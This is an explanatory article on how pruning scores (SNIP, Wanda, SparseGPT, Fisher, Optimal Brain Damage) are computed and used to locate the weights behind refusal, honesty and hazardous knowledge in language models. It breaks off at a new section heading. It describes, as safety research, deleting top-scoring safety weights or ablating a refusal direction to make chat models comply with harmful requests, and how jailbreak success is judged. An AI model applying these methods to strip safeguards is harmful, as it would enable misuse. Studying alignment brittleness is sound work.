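# Using pruning scores to find the parts of a language model that matter for safety

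## Refusal, honesty, hazardous knowledge and model compression

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by deleting some of the numbers it computes with. Engineers give each number a pruning score, a quick estimate of how much the network's output depends on it, and delete the lowest scorers. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues at Princeton University (2024) computed the scores on a chatbot's refusals of harmful requests and picked out the highest-scoring numbers, which might be the ones that make the model refuse. Other researchers have since applied the idea to harmful answers and dangerous facts. Developers and users also prune and otherwise shrink the models they run, which may weaken safety behaviour.

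### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. From the last layer's output it computes a probability for every possible next token. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their result to what came in. With some normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

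$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The running list $h$, known as the residual stream, is therefore the sum of the original token and everything the blocks have added so far, so it is reasonable to ask what one head or block contributes. Deleting a block removes one term from the sum, which is why the network still runs.

A network's activations are the numbers that flow through it, and they change with every input. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the matrices that multiply the activations, and they stay fixed once training ends. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each number between the two matrices is the activation of one neuron. The neuron itself consists of the row of weights in the first matrix that computes its input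 and the column of weights in the second that multiplies its activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use "neuron" only for these middle values, while Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral. The 8-billion-weight version has 34 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 feed-forward neurons, and its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. Its feed-forward blocks use three matrices instead of two, so each neuron accounts for about 12,000 weights, and the blocks together hold roughly 6 billion. Deleting a neuron is therefore much less precise than deleting a weight. A single neuron also often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, as Barez and colleagues explain.

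Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For a prompt and a response, the usual loss is $-\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$. If a model gives a certain refusal a probability of 0.5, the loss on that refusal is about 0.69; at a probability of 0.05, it is about 3. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The loss and the gradient both depend on the text. A weight can have a large gradient on refusals of criminal requests and almost none on cookery questions, which allows a pruning score to pick out one behaviour.

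### Three things to locate

Refusal means declining a harmful request. Developers instil it through alignment training, a late stage in which they tune an already fluent model to answer helpfully and decline some requests. Even a short refusal draws on general ability. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model asked for five steps to commit fraud has to parse the request for steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and word a suitable answer. Some of the weights behind a refusal will therefore also support ordinary, harmless tasks. Performance on those tasks is called utility.

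A model is honest when it says what it represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare the model's statement $S$, its belief $B$ and the truth. A lie is a statement with $S \neq B$, made so that the listener will accept it. A model whose belief is false is inaccurate, but it is still honest if it states that belief. To test for lies, Ren and colleagues first give the model a human-written prompt that offers it a reason to make a false statement. They then ask about the same matter three times without that pressure, add two indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no, and record a belief only if the answers agree. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the recorded belief.

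*Telling FIBS* (2026) instead targets the "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false, whatever the intent. This excludes misleading but true statements. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. The warning applies to all of these definitions. A test that only counts factual errors cannot distinguish lying from ignorance, because both produce false sentences.

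Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone do serious harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the standard measure of it in language models, with 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous facts, to avoid publishing the facts themselves. The biology questions, for instance, cover methods for reconstructing viruses but not recipes for smallpox. A model that scores near the 25% expected from guessing probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help an attacker, since it may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

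Refusal, hazardous knowledge and honesty pose different problems for a search through the weights. Refusal is a tendency to produce one sort of text after one sort of request. Hazardous knowledge is stored information, and there is some reason to look for it in the feed-forward blocks. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) argues that each neuron's incoming weights in these blocks match a pattern in the text and its outgoing weights add associated content. Honesty is a relation between what a model believes and what it says. It may have no weights of its own, because a change to either can break the match, and a fault that corrupts both in the same way leaves the model honest but wrong.

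The distinction between habit and information already shapes how developers protect models. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) distinguishes refusal training, which acts on a model's outputs, from unlearning, which acts on its weights, and filtering, which acts on its training data. Li and colleagues argue that removing dangerous knowledge is safer than training a model to withhold it, because a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, can extract a fact only if the model still contains it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests an earlier intervention with the same aim, filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. A pruning study that finds the weights behind refusal therefore does not show where the dangerous facts are stored.

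### Pruning and quantization

Unstructured pruning sets individual low-scoring weights to zero, and the fraction of zeros is the model's sparsity. It does little damage for the number of weights it removes, but the matrix keeps its original shape, and according to *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), even specialised software gets no relevant gain in speed or memory from unstructured pruning. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that keeps two weights in every consecutive group of four. Structured pruning removes entire neurons, attention heads or layers. This leaves a smaller, dense network that ordinary software can run, but it also deletes useful weights along with useless ones.

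Mistral built the Ministral 3 family by pruning a 24-billion-weight model. Its engineers removed layers and feed-forward neurons, narrowed the residual stream, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. This gave a 14-billion-weight model, which they pruned to 8 billion weights and then to 3 billion. The retraining matters for comparisons with research on pruning scores, where researchers usually delete weights and test the model without retraining it.

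Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and a 4-bit format allows only 16 different values. If the permitted values in a group of weights are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight in the matrices it covers, whereas pruning sets the weights it selects to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Some methods also quantize activations.

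People compress models mainly to save memory. In *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026), one common method, GPTQ, shrinks the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about 16 to about 5.7 gibibytes. People who run models at home or on a single graphics processor often have no other way to fit them in memory. In the user discussions studied in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), which covers the model-sharing site Hugging Face, people turn to quantization when they run out of memory. *ACE-Compression* (2026) tests five mainstream compression methods, of which three are forms of 4-bit quantization and two are forms of pruning.

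Large developers now release quantized models themselves. At 16 bits per weight, the 117 billion weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the released version fits on one 80-gigabyte processor because OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. These weights belong to the model's "experts", parallel feed-forward blocks of which only a few run for any one token. A survey of released 4-bit models in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) found that Moonshot AI did the same as OpenAI in Kimi K2 Thinking, quantizing the experts and keeping the attention blocks at higher precision.

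The timing of the rounding also matters. OpenAI ran gpt-oss's post-training, the stage that includes alignment training, with the quantization in place, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar procedure at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model trained this way learns to refuse with its weights already rounded. When a user downloads a finished model and compresses it, the rounding comes after safety training and can disturb what the model learned from it.

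Compression raises two questions about safety. Can scores designed to find dispensable weights also find the weights behind refusal, honesty or hazardous knowledge? Does a model still refuse the same requests after compression removes some of its weights or lowers their precision?

### Three meanings of "this part matters for refusal"

A researcher who says that some head, neuron or set of weights matters for refusal may be making any of three claims.

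The weakest claim is predictive: an observer can tell from the part's activity whether the model is about to refuse. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Wei and colleagues trained one for each attention head to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions, and used these probes as an alternative to pruning scores. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this criticism of probing studies in general. For example, a head might detect that a request concerns explosives and pass this information to a part of the model that doesn't affect refusal.

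A part of the model is necessary for refusal if refusal stops when the part is removed. Researchers test this by ablating the part, which means switching it off, and observing what the model does. Setting weights to zero is one kind of ablation, so pruning experiments mostly produce evidence about necessity. This evidence can mislead in two ways. Removing a part that supports all fluent writing will also end refusals, so a careful study measures utility as well. A study can also miss a part that contributes to refusal, because removing it may change nothing if another part does the same job. A pruning score only estimates the effect of deletion, usually for one weight at a time, and the estimate can be wrong when thousands of weights are removed together.

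A part is sufficient if activating it, or keeping it while disabling the rest, is enough to produce refusal. Testing this requires a different experiment, because deleting weights cannot show what they could do alone. The best-known example involves a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations, rather than a set of weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that erasing the direction made chat models comply with harmful instructions and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. On that basis, the paper calls the direction both necessary and sufficient.

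Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that can steer refusal need not be the only representation of it, so even that result does not rule out other mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found that models still refused many incomplete or unsupported requests after a safety-related direction was erased. A part may therefore be necessary for one kind of refusal and irrelevant to another. One type of evidence also does not guarantee another. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads that models needed for simple computations such as clock arithmetic. Probes could read the task from these heads, but moving their activations into another prompt did not transfer the computation.

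### Attack success rate and its judges

These experiments usually measure refusal with the attack success rate. Researchers send the model a list of harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, and report the share that succeed. A judge decides what counts as success, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate depends on that decision.

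The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". Wei and colleagues used a judge of this kind, which counts an attack as successful when the response lacks typical refusal wording. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases and also requires a response of at least 10 characters. Phrase matching takes very little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but it checks only for the absence of refusal, not for harmful help. It therefore counts unusually worded refusals as successes, along with gibberish, which heavily pruned models can produce.

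The alternative is to have a person or another language model read the response and judge whether it gives real assistance. These judges also make mistakes. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a safety classifier agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors counted safe responses as harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a model repeated a secret password while stating in French that it could not reveal it, and the judging model accepted the statement and passed the response as safe.

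Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of such errors into a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of these that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 10% of requests both before and after pruning, and a phrase-matching judge catches every case. Before pruning, the judge also wrongly counts 2% of the harmless responses as harmful. After pruning, 40% of the harmless responses are garbled text with no refusal phrase, so the judge counts those as harmful. The measured rate rises from about 12% to 46%, although the model is no more helpful to an attacker.

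The number of attempts per request also changes the figure. One jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined used 392 tries per request. With that many tries, a request that has a 1% chance of success each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Wei and colleagues sampled one response per request to measure ordinary use, and five to measure attacks that manipulate how the model picks its words.

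## How pruning scores are calculated

The direct way to learn how much a weight matters is to set it to zero, run the model on some text and see how much the loss changes. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, point out that a network with $m$ weights needs $m+1$ such runs, one for the intact network and one for each deletion. This is infeasible for a model with 8 billion weights. Pruning scores instead estimate the change from a few passes over a small set of example texts, called the calibration data. Nearly all pruning scores come from one formula and differ in which of its terms they keep.

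### The loss after a deletion

A Taylor expansion predicts how a function will change from its slope and curvature at the current point. If each weight $w_i$ changes by an amount $\delta_i$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j + \dots$$

$g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$. The curvature $H_{ii}$ is the rate at which that gradient changes with weight $i$, and $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which it changes with a different weight, $w_j$. These second derivatives form the Hessian matrix. The dots stand for higher-order terms, which all the scores below leave out.

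Deleting one weight means setting $\delta_i = -w_i$ and leaving the others alone, so the interaction terms disappear:

$$\Delta L_i \approx -g_i w_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii} w_i^2$$

In this example, a single unit has a large weight of 2.0 and a small weight of 0.5. The large weight receives an input of 0.1 and the small weight an input of 1.0, so the output is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The target is 1.0 and the loss is half the squared error, or 0.045. For this loss, each gradient is the error (0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3) times the weight's input, which gives −0.03 for the large weight and −0.3 for the small one. The curvatures are the squared inputs, 0.01 and 1.0.

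The first-order terms $-g_i w_i$ are then 0.06 and 0.15, and the second-order terms are 0.02 and 0.125. They add up to 0.08 for the large weight and 0.275 for the small one. Deleting each weight separately confirms these estimates. Without the large weight, the output falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.125, an increase of 0.08. Without the small weight, the output falls to 0.2 and the loss rises to 0.32, an increase of 0.275. The estimates are exact because this loss has no terms above second order, but a transformer's loss does.

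| Score | Formula | Large weight (2.0) | Small weight (0.5) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w\rvert$ | 2.0 | 0.5 | none |
| Wanda | $\lvert w\rvert\,\lVert x\rVert$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | forward pass |
| SNIP | $\lvert w\,g\rvert$ | 0.06 | 0.15 | forward and backward pass |
| Fisher pruning | $\tfrac12 w^2 g^2$ | 0.0018 | 0.011 | forward and backward pass |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac12 H_{ii} w^2$ | 0.02 | 0.125 | about as much as a gradient |
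| Actual deletion | $\Delta L_i$ | 0.08 | 0.275 | one forward pass per weight |

A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then goes from the loss back through the layers and computes the gradients of all the weights at once. Magnitude is the only score in the table that ranks the large weight higher, because it doesn't depend on the inputs, and the large weight's inputs are close to zero.

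### Magnitude and curvature

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, which amounts to dropping the gradient from the expansion and treating all the curvatures as equal. It works reasonably well on many smaller networks but poorly on large language models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that under magnitude pruning, the 175-billion-weight model OPT-175B kept its accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. The score also uses no calibration data, so it is the same whatever behaviour a researcher is studying and cannot identify the weights behind a particular one, such as refusal.

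*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) sought to replace the assumption that small weights are unimportant. It assumes that training has converged, so the first-order term is zero; that the loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible; and that weights do not interact, so the effect of deleting several is the sum of the separate effects. These approximations leave the score $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$. The last one was necessary because the full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which came to some 6.5 million entries for the paper's handwritten-digit network of about 2,600 weights. A model with 8 billion weights would have about $6\times10^{19}$. The diagonal entries alone take about as much computation as a gradient. Deleting weights in order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size.

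Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), objected to ignoring interactions. In every problem they examined, many off-diagonal entries of the Hessian were as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight $w_q$ and at the same time adjusts all the others to limit the damage. The best adjustment and the loss increase that remains after it are

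$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad \Delta L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $e_q$ is a vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The unit above shows what the adjustment can do. If the target is 0.7, the unit is already at its minimum, and deleting the large weight costs 0.02. Raising the small weight from 0.5 to 0.7 brings that cost down to zero. With one example such a repair is always available (and the Hessian has no inverse, so the formula needs a small correction). With many examples the inputs vary, and one weight can seldom stand in for another on all of them.

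Hassibi and Stork tested the methods on a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining did not fix the mistake. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero. The computation it requires grows with the number of training examples times the square of the number of weights, so it is impractical for a whole language model. It also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. This is unhelpful in an ablation study, because a researcher who wants to know whether refusal depends on a weight needs to see the damage from deleting it without that adjustment.

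### Gradients

Optimal Brain Damage keeps the curvature term and drops the gradient term. SNIP does the reverse. Lee and colleagues multiply each weight by a switch $c_j$ that equals 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone. They then treat the switch as a continuous dial and ask how fast the loss changes as it starts to turn down from 1. Since the network uses the product $c_jw_j$, the chain rule gives

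$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = w_j g_j$$

and the score is the absolute value $|w_jg_j|$. One forward and one backward pass produce it for all the weights together. The plain gradient $g_j$ measures the effect of adding a small fixed amount to a weight, whereas $w_jg_j$ measures the effect of shrinking it by a small percentage, which is closer to deletion.

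Lee and colleagues designed the score for untrained networks, where gradients are large. On a trained network, it can miss weights that matter. Suppose the target in the example is 0.7, exactly what the unit produces. The error is zero, so both gradients and both SNIP scores are zero, yet deleting one weight would raise the loss by 0.02 and deleting the other would raise it by 0.125. Similarly, if a chatbot gives its standard refusal a probability near 1, the loss on that refusal is near zero and so are the gradients. Researchers use only the ranking of the scores, so small scores are not a problem in themselves, but the ranking then depends on the small gradients that remain.

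Squared gradients offer a cheap substitute for curvature. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018) replaces $H_{ii}$ with the average squared gradient over $N$ examples:

$$\Delta L_i \approx \frac{w_i^2}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i}^2$$

The average is an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a change in the weight. The Fisher information equals the curvature if those predictions match the real distribution of the data. The paper leaves out the first-order term because including it made the pruned networks worse. The substitute still has SNIP's blind spot, because if the gradient is zero on every example, its square is too.

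This score has several variants. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) derives a score equal to the size of the weight times the square root of its Fisher information, after making what it calls "gross simplifying assumptions". This is close to SNIP averaged over examples, which multiplies the size of the weight by its mean absolute gradient. The Fisher version uses the root mean square gradient instead, which gives more influence to a few examples with very large gradients. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) uses the mean squared gradient and leaves out the size of the weight, so a weight that is already almost zero can score high even though deleting it would change almost nothing.

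Some training algorithms already keep a running total of squared gradients, so pruning scores can use it without extra passes. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses that total to prune an image classifier and finds the result slightly worse than proper Fisher pruning but much better than random deletion. This shortcut is of little use for finding refusal weights, because a refusal score needs gradients computed on refusals, and the total reflects whatever data the training run used.

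### One layer at a time

SparseGPT avoids the model's loss altogether. Frantar and Alistarh take each weight matrix $W$ separately, record the inputs $X$ that reach it on the calibration data, and look for a sparse matrix whose outputs stay close to the originals. The quantity to minimise is the squared difference between the old outputs $WX$ and the new ones. This is a quadratic function of the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact for deleting a single weight. The relevant Hessian is $XX^\top$, up to a constant factor. It depends only on the inputs, so all the rows of the matrix start from the same one. With a small constant $\lambda$ to make the inverse stable, the score is

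$$S_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

The method then adjusts the remaining weights, as in Optimal Brain Surgeon. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the layer's width. Frantar and Alistarh pruned models with 175 billion weights in under four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which needs no matrix inverse and makes no adjustment. Its score is the size of the weight times the norm of the input it receives:

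$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of squares of input $j$ over all the calibration tokens. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score equals the square of the Wanda score if $\lambda$ is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated. In the worked example, halving the squares of the Wanda scores 0.2 and 0.5 gives 0.02 and 0.125, which equal the second-order (curvature) terms. Wanda is in effect Optimal Brain Damage applied to a single layer's output instead of the final loss.

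Inputs matter so much in language models because their sizes are very uneven. In models with more than roughly 6 billion weights, a few positions in the residual stream carry values about 100 times larger than the rest, and the model depends on them. Sun and colleagues compared magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The intact model scored 5.68. Perplexity rose to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda. After the forward pass, SparseGPT took 203 seconds to compute the scores and Wanda took about half a second. The standard calibration set was 128 passages of web text, but Wanda reached a perplexity of 7.66 with a single passage.

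A Wanda score doesn't account for what happens after the layer, so a weight can have a large effect on an output that later layers don't use. Comparing scores between outputs therefore makes little sense, and Wanda ranks each weight only against others in the same row of the matrix, which all feed the same output. Ranking across the whole layer gave a worse perplexity, 7.95. When researchers use the score to locate the weights behind a behaviour, ranking by row means that every row contributes the same share of top-scoring weights, whether or not it has anything to do with that behaviour.

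The Wanda formula does not use the target either, so the scores in the example are 0.2 and 0.5 whether the target is 1.0, 0.7 or any other value. A high Wanda score on refusals therefore means that a weight passes on a strong signal while the model is processing a refusal, not that the weight makes the refusal more likely. SNIP comes closer to estimating that effect.

### Whole heads and neurons

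The switch that Lee and colleagues attached to a single weight can also be attached to an attention head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply the output of head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$ and score the head by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

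where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$. This again takes one forward and one backward pass.

For neurons there is a choice about how to combine the scores of the individual weights. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, compare two options for a set of weights $\mathcal S$:

$$\Big(\sum_{s\in\mathcal S} g_sw_s\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s\in\mathcal S}(g_sw_s)^2$$

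Squaring the sum gives the same score as a switch on the neuron's output would. It lets a weight that raises the loss offset one that lowers it, as happens when they are deleted together. Summing the squares counts every weight as a contribution, whatever its direction. Molchanov and colleagues found that the square of the sum agreed poorly with the measured effect of deletion when the set of weights was very large, because average gradients shrink towards zero as training converges. With suitable choices, their scores had a rank correlation above 93% with the effect of removing each unit from large image classifiers.

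Attention heads are few enough to test directly. Ablating each one in the 8-billion-weight Ministral 3 model takes 1,088 runs over the calibration data, while ablating each feed-forward neuron would take about 487,000. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) combine direct testing with pruning scores for models that read both images and text. They shrink one head at a time almost to nothing and measure how much the model's output on harmful requests changes. They then use SNIP, Wanda or SparseGPT scores to choose individual weights inside the heads with the largest effect.

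### From compression to location

To locate a behaviour, a researcher computes SNIP or Wanda scores on examples of it and deletes the highest-scoring weights, whereas compression deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Researchers had used pruning scores to locate other behaviours before anyone applied the method to refusal. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used SNIP to find the parts of an image network that produce a chosen feature. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) computed Michel and colleagues' head score separately for each task and removed the heads that ranked highest for one task. *ConceptPrune* (2024) used Wanda on an image generator and zeroed the top-scoring weights in each row to stop it from drawing a particular concept.

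For refusal, the calibration data consist of harmful requests paired with responses that decline them. Wei and colleagues compute the SNIP loss on the response alone, given the request. The gradient still flows back through the model's processing of the request, so a weight that helps to recognise a harmful request can score high. For Wanda, they record activations only at the response tokens, so such a weight scores high only if its inputs are also large there.

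To leave out weights that also support ordinary tasks, Wei and colleagues compute a second set of scores on harmless instructions and their answers. Within each row they take the top $q$% of weights by safety score, $S^s(q)$, and the top $p$% by utility score, $S^u(p)$, and keep the set difference:

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

Suppose a row has 4,096 weights and both thresholds are 5%, so each list contains about 205 weights. If 150 weights appear on both lists, the set difference contains the remaining 55, and the researcher deletes those. In Llama 2 chat models, deleting weights chosen this way removed most refusals and reduced utility only slightly.

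The set difference depends heavily on the thresholds. A larger $p$ protects more weights and makes the set smaller, while a larger $q$ adds weights with a weaker connection to refusal. Wei and colleagues tried values of both from 0.1 to 90. The procedure compares the ranks of scores, not their sizes, so in the example, a weight in 206th place for utility counts as expendable even if its utility score is almost the same as that of the weight above it. The utility list can protect only the abilities that the harmless examples exercise. If they contain no arithmetic, the set difference may include weights that the model needs for arithmetic.

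Wei and colleagues devised a parallel method for patterns that are spread over a whole matrix. Their ActSVD takes a layer's outputs $WX$ on the calibration responses and finds the few directions that account for most of their variation. A projection matrix, $\Pi^s$ for safety data and $\Pi^u$ for utility data, keeps only the part of an output that lies along those directions. In place of the set difference, they subtract from the weights

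$$\Delta W = (I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W$$

which is the part of the matrix that matters for safety and lies outside the directions that matter for utility.

### Signed and absolute scores

SNIP discards the sign of $w_ig_i$, so its score doesn't distinguish weights that support a response from weights that work against it. By the expansion, deleting a weight changes the loss by about $-w_ig_i$. Deletion therefore raises the loss on the response when $w_ig_i$ is negative, which means the weight was helping to produce it, and makes the response more likely when $w_ig_i$ is positive.

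In the worked example with a target of 1.0, both products are negative (−0.06 and −0.15) and both weights help. If the target is 0.4 instead, below the output of 0.7, the error becomes +0.3 and both products turn positive. The absolute scores are still 0.06 and 0.15, but deleting either weight now lowers the loss, by 0.04 for the large weight and 0.025 for the small one. A researcher who deleted the weight with the highest absolute score to impair the unit would therefore improve its performance.

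Lee and colleagues ignored the sign because they were choosing which connections to keep before training. A connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping at that stage, since training can adjust it. Absolute values also prevent cancellation between examples. If a head contributes +0.3 on half the examples and −0.3 on the other half, its signed average is zero although it matters on every one. For this reason, Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial, and Wei and colleagues take it for each example before averaging. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) instead averages the gradient over the data before taking the absolute value, so opposite contributions cancel.

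Taking absolute values before averaging also takes more computation, because it requires a separate gradient for each example. Averaging the signed scores requires only the gradient of the average loss, which an ordinary backward pass over a batch provides.

The sign of a score helps identify the weights that produce a behaviour. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, use signed scores to choose which weights to delete and absolute scores to choose which to protect. This makes sense because only weights that support the unwanted behaviour are candidates for deletion, while a change in either direction to how the model handles ordinary text may do harm.

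### What first-order scores miss

A first-order score extrapolates from the slope at the current weights, and deleting a weight may be too large a change for this to be accurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the same kind of estimate for activations, which uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing one component's activation with its value on another input. They propose checking each estimate by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order term. A ratio far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, but near 1 the error may be as large as the estimate. For the unit with target 1.0, the ratio is 0.33 for the large weight and 0.83 for the small one.

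Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error arises in the later layers that a change passes through, and very little comes from the curvature of the component itself. So a correction based on the component alone made the estimates worse. Their own correction uses one extra backward pass to compute the second-order term through the whole network. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it that splits the change into five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82%.

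Gradients can also miss an important component. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways this happens with activations. An attention head may put nearly all its attention on one token, so a small change doesn't shift its attention but a large one would. Or a component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel in the gradient because they have opposite signs. In either case the component gets a score near zero, and later stages of the study won't examine it.

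Adding up the scores of individual weights also ignores interactions between them. Deleting both weights in the example takes the output to zero and raises the loss by 0.455, but the separate increases, 0.08 and 0.275, add up to only 0.355. The missing 0.1 is the interaction term, $H_{12}w_1w_2 = 0.1\times1.0\times2.0\times0.5$. Le Cun and colleagues saw the same discrepancy in their digit network, where the sum of the scores predicted the loss well until they had deleted about 30% of the weights, after which the actual loss rose faster. A set of 1,000 weights has 499,500 pairs, so computing all the interactions soon becomes impractical. *OrthoReg* (2020) similarly criticizes adding up scores for whole filters in image networks, because the sum assumes that the filters are independent, when filters in the same layer are often highly correlated.

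Redundancy is an extreme case, because even ablation can miss a redundant part. For example, a model might refuse whenever a signal exceeds 1, with two heads that each contribute 2 to the signal. The total is far above the threshold, so the gradient for each head is close to zero. Deleting either head leaves a signal of 2, so the model still refuses, and it stops refusing only when both are deleted.

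Real attention heads show something like this. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of a translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. When they removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, quality held up until about 20% were gone and then fell sharply. Choosing the removal order by gradient score worked better than choosing it by the measured effect of removing each head alone, so exact measurements of single heads are not necessarily the better guide to what a group of heads does.

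A partial remedy is to delete a few components, recompute the scores and repeat. Molchanov and colleagues removed about 2% of the filters at each step because the contributions of the remaining filters changed as others were deleted. Wei and colleagues, who studied refusal, and Orgad and colleagues, who studied harmful answers, instead used the scores to pick a set of weights, deleted the whole set and measured the model's behaviour. This measurement includes the effects of all interactions within the set, but it cannot reveal a backup mechanism whose weights scored too low to be chosen.

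## What pruned image classifiers lose

Compression methods are designed to preserve a network's average performance, but that average can stay almost the same while performance on a few kinds of input falls sharply. For a chatbot, requests it should refuse might be one of those kinds. The earliest detailed evidence of these uneven losses comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

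### Classes and images that change

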